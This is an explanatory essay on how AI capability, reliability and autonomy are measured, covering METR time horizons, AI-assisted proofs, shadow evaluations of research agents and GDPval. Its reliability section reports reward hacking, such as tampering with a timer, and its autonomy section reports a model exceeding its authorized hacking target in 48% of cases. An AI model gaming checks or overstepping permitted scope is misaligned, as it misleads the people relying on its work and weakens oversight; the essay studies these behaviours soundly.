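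| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. If one ability determined every score, the model that led overall should also have led in software, apart from noise. But the differences are small. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 20 points higher on the overall index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, so 3 points is about two months of progress. A person with this profile would seem slightly better at mathematics than at programming.

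Unevenness is more serious when people give models open-ended work. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, before its release and judged it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) deliberately defines AGI narrowly, as an AI that does as well as most human experts on most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick says that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. So even if Mollick had called Fable 5.2 AGI without qualification, that wouldn't have meant it met the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

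Mollick tested Fable on a wide range of tasks. Given a single prompt, Fable turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for converting the keyboard. When asked to launch a business, Fable considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a newsletter telling equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students, but stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

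The weaknesses were clearest when Mollick asked Fable for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable produced an accurate but joyless website full of tests. When told to make it beautiful, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of poems without checking what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point each one out.

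A definition that requires ability at "most" tasks can ignore a few tasks that an AI can't do at all, but it can't ignore this kind of jaggedness, because weak judgment about whether the result is any good affects almost every large task and may spoil work that is otherwise expert. Mollick's evidence is only one person's experience. No human experts attempted the same projects from the same short instructions, and Mollick wasn't always sure whether the fault lay with Fable or with the request. However, a more formal trial points the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index met the trial's standard for an employee.

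### What the proofs add

The strongest evidence that expert-level performance implies general ability is now a mathematical proof rather than an exam score. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even numbers, all the inputs for which the zeta function equals zero lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. The positions of these zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, and a great deal of other mathematics had assumed that Riemann was right.

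The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom one, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut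 for the determinant. Under the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

These results avoid the main objections to exam scores. Contamination is impossible, because nobody had an answer for the models to memorize, and no examiner had made sure that the problem was solvable. The best mathematicians had tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis for generations and failed, so "PhD-level" would understate the ability needed to solve it.

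Claude also did more than quickly combine familiar methods. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account that he found a promising way to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, astonished Alpöge. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had used many things people had already toyed with. His first impression of the new proof was that it did something completely different.

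By Alpöge's account, an expert chose the problem and the approach, so the proof is also not an example of AI working alone. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Claude as making technical advances beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics.

Famous successes also don't show how often AI succeeds. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that an internal version had solved ten major open problems, using computation that would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its previous model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. The ten solutions are still impressive, but they are a poor guide to whether the model would solve another major problem.

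Gary Marcus accused people excited by those ten results of the fallacy of composition (assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole). He argues in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that even in people, brilliance at mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at writing or at understanding relationships. This is compatible with the evidence for g, which is only about tendencies. The objection succeeds against the claim that a great proof guarantees general intelligence, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that a great proof makes ability elsewhere more likely.

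Marcus's second argument addresses the modest claim. Mathematics is unusual because software can check the answers and developers can easily produce vast numbers of practice problems with answers that are certain to be right. Coding is similar, but nobody can check a military strategy that way. If these advantages explain AI's success in mathematics, we shouldn't expect equal success in fields that lack them.

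The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed about AI than Marcus, draws nearly the same boundary. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He fears that this includes making better AI, so even the narrower conclusion frightens him. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

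### Research that nobody can check automatically

AI research is a good place to test this explanation because it combines programming, which software can check, with judgments that software can't confirm. A group from Princeton and other institutions designed what it calls shadow evaluations for this kind of work. The group includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that AGI is not a milestone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent and asked people who had written the original papers to review the results as if for the conference.

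The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and acceptance depends partly on chance. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. The authors in the shadow evaluations had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agents' work in detail.

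One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had web access, extra computing power for experiments, $3,000 to spend on the model, and five days, which the organizers extended to six.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. They criticized the research as well as the presentation. The agent that wrote the second paper had tried a few ways to use a model's internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signals existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the first, found its experiments bizarre and hard to understand.

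Both reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own first attempts, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never changed direction in the 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

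The agents also had plenty of warning. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own internal reviewer raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. It did not recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of 11 collaborators, 9 had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers look better. One agent produced a minor finding that interested the reviewers, about what models learn from training on the style of bad behavior without its content.

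### What two rejections can show

Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, while one with a 90% success rate would do so only 1% of the time. So the rejections are good evidence against near-certain success on questions like these, but not against frequent success. The detailed logs are more informative than the count because they show agents failing in similar ways, and by a wide margin, on unrelated questions.

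The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They released the reviews and many of the records so others could check their interpretation. The study also measured the agents against a conference's standards, not a person with the same six days. The original authors took much longer, and many new doctoral students would presumably fail to write an acceptable paper in a week. A failed paper is therefore evidence that the agents can't yet replace a research team, but weaker evidence that they are less capable than one person with a PhD.

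The harness may have contributed to these failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced the agents to restart 19 times, and they lost some of their accumulated context each time. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggested that managing time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the harness as much as on the model. To check, the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better by finding a real dataset, but it made many of the same mistakes. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

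The study didn't test Astra, Fable 5.2 or the internal models behind November's proofs. Software could check the Riemann proof and not the rejected papers, but the two cases also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI is brilliant when software can check its work and poor when it can't.

| | Riemann proof | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal version of Claude, November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one repeat |
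| Human direction | An expert chose the approach | A research question and general instructions |
| Available check | Lean accepts or rejects each step | Written criticism from AI reviewers |
| Final judge | Proof-checking software | Authors of the original papers |

A stronger model, or a supervisor like Alpöge, might have rescued the two papers. But within each run, the agents did well at getting code to work, where errors are obvious, and badly at deciding whether an experiment was worth doing. This contrast is better evidence for Marcus's explanation than the papers' failure, because the model, the harness and the amount of help stayed the same throughout each run.

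It can't be the whole explanation, though. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which the agents knew about and could have checked by counting pages. The agents could also see how much time and money they had left. And in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps prove the theorem, so Claude must have had some judgment about which ideas to pursue. Whether developers can check results during training may matter more. They can reward a model for millions of correct proofs, but they have no comparable supply of research projects with reliable judgments of whether each was worth doing.

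If that is right, better AI reviewers could close much of the gap by providing those verdicts. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected the bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers saw no good ones, so they may reject everything. Researchers could distinguish the explanations directly by giving the models that produced November's proofs new, unpublished research questions, with no expert to guide them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

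## Reliability: how often a system succeeds

Claude had to prove the Riemann hypothesis only once. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so failed attempts would have wasted little except Anthropic's computing time. But a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers needs every payment to be right, and nobody may notice a wrong one for weeks.

"AI can do this" may therefore mean that a system has done a task once, that it succeeds about half the time, or that people can trust it to succeed. November's proofs are evidence that a system succeeded once. METR publishes the best-known graph of AI progress, which mostly shows what systems can do half the time. Anyone who wants to hand a job over to a system needs to know whether they can trust it to succeed, which is the hardest of the three claims to test.

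### One success in many tries, or success every time

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of succeeding each time it tries a task, and one try doesn't affect the next. Researchers describe the results of k tries with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one try succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

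An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of solving a task at least once in five tries (pass@5) and a 33% chance of solving it all five times (pass^5). Its developer and a critic could therefore describe its reliability very differently and both be truthful.

Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the successful try, as Lean does for proofs and a thorough set of automatic tests does nearly as well for programs. Pass^k is better for an agent that answers customers, since each customer gets only one answer. The two measures can differ even for very good systems. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models rarely missed an easy question but failed at least once on about one in seven groups of similar questions.

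In practice p varies from task to task, and an average can hide this. Suppose an erratic agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, while a predictable one always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 50%. With six tries at each task, the erratic agent succeeds at least once on 98% of tasks and every time on fewer than 2%. For the predictable agent, both figures are 50%. Most employers would prefer the predictable agent once they knew which tasks it could do.

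Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had an even chance of success, GPT-5's pass@6 would be about 66% and its pass^6 about 34%. So trying again helps much less than the formula suggests, because many failures would happen again. But one success on a task is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 would succeed again.

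### How small errors add up

A long job can fail at any step. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing a 20-step job is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. To complete 95% of such jobs, it would have to get each step right 99.74% of the time, or make about one mistake in 390 steps instead of one in 20.

A modest improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability. If the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the success rate on 20-step jobs rises from 36% to 82%, and on 100-step jobs from less than 1% to 37%.

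The assumption that one mistake ruins the job is too strict for most work, because people often make mistakes and usually notice them in time. If the agent caught and fixed half of its mistakes, it would in effect get 97.5% of steps right and would complete 60% of the 20-step jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that AI could do longer tasks mainly because it had become more reliable and better at adapting to its mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use.

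### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, the measure behind METR's graph. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

The method starts with a set of tasks, originally 170, that a program can score. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one task, the agent has to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and working out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

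METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

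Next, METR runs an agent six times on each task and records how often it succeeds. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the length of the task and P is the agent's chance of success. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two changes the odds of success as much as going from one hour to two. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

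The result measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A developer can't get a long horizon by stringing short tasks together. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

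### What the horizons have been

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives some of the results, along with the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee reports.

| Model | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
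| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so its current values for the older models may differ a little from these.

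From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. For models released since 2023, METR's newer tasks give a doubling time of 131 days.

The individual figures, particularly the recent ones, are much less certain than the trend. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and an upper limit has to come from tasks that a model fails. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned readers to take the talk of noise literally. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set.

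The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or about two working days. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, on Ethan Mollick's blog One Useful Thing, puts the longest horizon that spring at 17 hours, already past that limit. It adds that other studies suggest 17 weeks or more by now. That figure isn't the same kind of measurement, since it is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

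### What happens at 80% and 99%

Someone who needs a job done properly needs a success rate higher than 50%, and the horizon at higher rates can be much shorter. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, using its older tasks, the 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

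The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of length h:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 of the 50% horizon, because two to the power of −0.32 is 0.8. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. It was actually 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of about one fifth for earlier AI models, also below 0.32.

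METR's curve can fit Opus 4.5 because β can vary. The curve passes through 50% at 289 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes when β is about 0.58, which makes it very flat. It therefore gives Opus 4.5 a lower chance of success than Ord's model does on short tasks and a higher chance on long ones. For a 19-hour task, four times Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, Ord's model gives a 6% chance and METR's curve gives 31%.

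The two give very different estimates for very high reliability. Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the fitted curve gives about seven seconds, roughly the time a person needs to pick the shell script from a list of four files. Neither figure deserves much trust, since each extends a formula well beyond the results it was chosen to fit.

METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on choices of method and on any broken tasks. If the scoring program is wrong for one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but even if it is right, we still wouldn't know how short the 99% horizon is today.

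### Why the curve might be flat

A flat curve suggests that a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it. Some short tasks presumably contain something the agent can't do at all, and some long ones consist of routine work it does well.

Ord's model can produce a flat curve if it mixes two kinds of task. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 50 hours on the other half. Overall, the 50% horizon is then about two and a half hours and the 80% horizon is about 22 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.15, less than half of what Ord's model gives for a single kind of task. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length, which fits this explanation. A flat curve could also be partly noise, since METR's older set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or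 more.

If the explanation is right, an overall success rate is a misleading measure of how useful an agent is. In the example, the agent succeeds on half of all tasks that take a person two and a half hours, but on 97% of the easier kind and 3% of the harder kind. A user who could tell the two kinds apart could rely on the agent for the easier half of the work instead of having to check everything.

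### Success that is only apparent

All of these figures depend on the successes being real. An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program run 30 times faster might tamper with the timer instead. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then several people review them and correct the scores. In January it removed or rewrote some tasks because they were too easy to cheat on.

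Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent attempts tasks that take people five hours, and out of every ten runs, five are honest successes, two are cheats and three are failures. There are several defensible ways to calculate its success rate. The table shows the 50% horizon that each would imply on a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate at five hours | Implied 50% horizon |
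|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | 5 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 62.5% | 12 hours |
| As success | 70% | 21 hours |

The agent did the same things in every row. Because the curve is flat, a small change in the success rate moves the time horizon a long way. METR had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, getting three incompatible horizons depending on how it scored cheating.

For reliability, cheating should count as failure, because the person who asked for the work didn't get it. Cheating may even be worse than an ordinary failure if that person believes the job is done. But counting it as failure can underestimate the model's capability, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not been there.

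### Is 50% too low a bar?

Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded to the alarm over METR's result for Mythos Preview. Some people had said that the model broke METR's graph by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus pointed out that this was true only at a 50% success rate. METR's tasks still had plenty of room to measure improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. Marcus considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a graph based on 50% success doesn't address it.

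Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is a good example of what the 50% graph leaves out. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has only a modest effect on forecasts, though. If a model's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, it has to double between three and four times to reach the current 50% horizon. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, requiring 80% would delay any given milestone by a little over a year, provided the trend continues and the ratio stays the same. Requiring 99% could delay it by far longer, and nobody knows how much.

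The skilled professionals METR hired didn't always succeed either. In the largest group of tasks in the original set, Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts, of which 286 (51%) were successful. These people were working quickly on unfamiliar problems, and would probably do better in their own jobs, where they could ask a colleague or come back to the problem the next day. Even so, a model that succeeds half the time on one of the harder tasks may be doing about as well as the people it is compared with.

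Marcus also objects that the graph covers only software tasks, and doubts that Mythos Preview could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR agrees that the graph doesn't measure general ability. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another kind of work.

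### Are the tasks and the people realistic?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. Witkin's first reason is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program must be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgment. The agent doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, it rarely has to make limited resources last, and its mistakes rarely do lasting harm. Witkin took this list from METR's paper and credits METR for being open about the problem.

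METR had tried to find out how much difference this makes. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence against the charge that tidy tasks create an illusion of progress, but it answers Witkin's main point less well, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

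Witkin's second reason is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, whom the essay describes as METR's peers. The choice of people does affect the times. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. METR therefore says that its horizons describe what a new hire or a freelancer could do in the time, rather than what an employee who knows the project could do.

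In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times would affect the results. ErnestScribbler noted that METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from an estimate. METR also ignores failed attempts, which probably makes tasks seem shorter than they are, since people who would have needed a very long time are more likely to give up. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

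The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR's people were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. So Witkin's complaint about the sample is a good reason to distrust a statement such as "AI can do 12 hours of work", but not to doubt that AI is improving fast. ErnestScribbler mentions one bias that could affect the trend and that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they really are compared with the short ones.

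### The November 2026 update

METR has since changed its tests in the direction its critics wanted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tests include much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

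In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are very different from most office work, and neither result gives a success rate comparable to a time horizon. But the results agree with the shadow evaluations, in which agents were better at engineering than at choosing experiments, a difference that longer tasks alone would not have revealed.

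Company data also suggests that benchmark horizons overstate how long a task AI can handle in real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's graph with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At the 80% level, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam attributes this to the choice of tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, which favors tidy problems. The gap is large even at the 50% level. METR gave Opus 4.6 a 12-hour horizon in February, yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents, using newer models, completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

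## Autonomy: finishing real work without help

OpenAI's figure of 46% counts only the tasks its agents finished without a person stepping in. Tasks that needed a researcher's correction were excluded, however good the result. The figure therefore measures autonomy, which is how far a system completes work without a person directing, correcting or rescuing it.

Autonomy is separate from both ability and reliability. A thermostat keeps a house warm all winter without help, so it is autonomous and reliable, but it can do only one simple thing. The version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis has far more ability, but it relied on an expert to choose the approach. A payroll program that waits for a manager to approve every payment may never make a mistake, yet it has hardly any autonomy.

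*Defining AI Agents* describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. The payroll program might have that capacity, and the manager might simply prefer to check its work. A system's autonomy in practice depends on what its users allow as well as what it can do.

### Degrees of autonomy

Levels of AGI, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives autonomy its own scale, separate from performance and generality. At level 0 a person works without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool that does small chores, such as correcting spelling, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarizing a stack of documents. At level 3 it is a collaborator that shares the work as an equal, and at level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives feedback. Only at level 5, called "agent", does the AI work entirely alone, so most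 of what the industry calls agents would not qualify.

A more capable system makes the higher levels possible, but its users can still choose a lower one. Someone might use a level 5 system only to correct spelling.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also grade autonomy from none to full. They treat it as one of four properties of an agent, along with generality, goal complexity, and efficacy, which is how much the agent can change its surroundings. Separating autonomy from efficacy is useful because people tend to worry about the two together. An agent that roams freely inside a computer game affects almost no one, so it can do less damage than a less autonomous agent that needs approval for large payments.

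The systems of late 2026 are hard to place on either scale because their placement depends on the task. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system has a lot of independence in carrying out a task but little in choosing one. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, decided which results to pursue, and often intervened in the work. In the six months or so before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

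### What an assignment adds to an exam question

In one project from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance jobs, a client wanted a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a new bathroom. The client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs of the site and some measurements. An exam question on the same subject might give the bathroom's length and width and ask whether a certain bathtub would fit.

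The exam question contains every fact needed to answer it. For the real project, the agent has to find the facts in the files and decide which to trust if a photograph and the scan conflict. It has to guess what the client would like, since "several furniture layouts" could mean many things. Then it has to operate 3D software and check in the finished picture whether the door hits the bathtub. At any point, it may also need to decide whether to ask the client a question or carry on.

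Some very capable models still struggle to guess what someone wants. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. It is most useful when the user sets up the work so that this weakness doesn't matter. That is one reviewer's judgment, though Mowshowitz adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

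An agent's judgment about when to ask for help is hard to score. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it keeps working on other parts of the job while it waits, and if no answer comes it makes sensible assumptions, except about consequential decisions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. A good employee might have done the same. But an evaluator who counts every human reply as an intervention would mark Claude down for asking, and would give full marks to an agent that deployed the repair without permission if it happened to work.

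An agent should also stop when it can't do the job by permitted means. OpenAI tested this with difficult or impossible hacking tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI normally adds, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

People who use agents make mistakes too. *Defining AI Agents* cites research by Shome and colleagues, who found that some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give the agent any instruction because they didn't know how far it would go, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling".

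### GDPval: when the brief contains everything

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, uses realistic work from 44 occupations in nine economic sectors but removes some of these difficulties. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the tasks were designed by professionals with at least four years of experience and an average of 14. In one task, the model must act as a police firearms trainer and write a report for the chief of police on buying new rifles.

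One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that the tasks would take an expert four to seven hours on average. OpenAI had both AIs and other experts do them. A third group then compared the results without knowing which came from an AI, spending about an hour on each comparison. The score is the share of tasks on which these graders rated the AI's work at least as good as the expert's. An AI exactly as good as the experts would score about 50%, or somewhat more because ties count in its favor.

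Claude Opus 4.1 came close to that level in the first results. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, up from 38.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking the first model to perform at or above human expert level "on well-specified tasks".

Each GDPval prompt comes with the brief, the data and the formatting requirements. Transformer notes that models seemed to do less well in occupations that depend on inferring what a client means but doesn't say, or on relationships that people build slowly. Even with a full brief, the first models lost mainly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow the instructions exactly. Factual errors were a smaller problem, so more expert knowledge would not have helped much.

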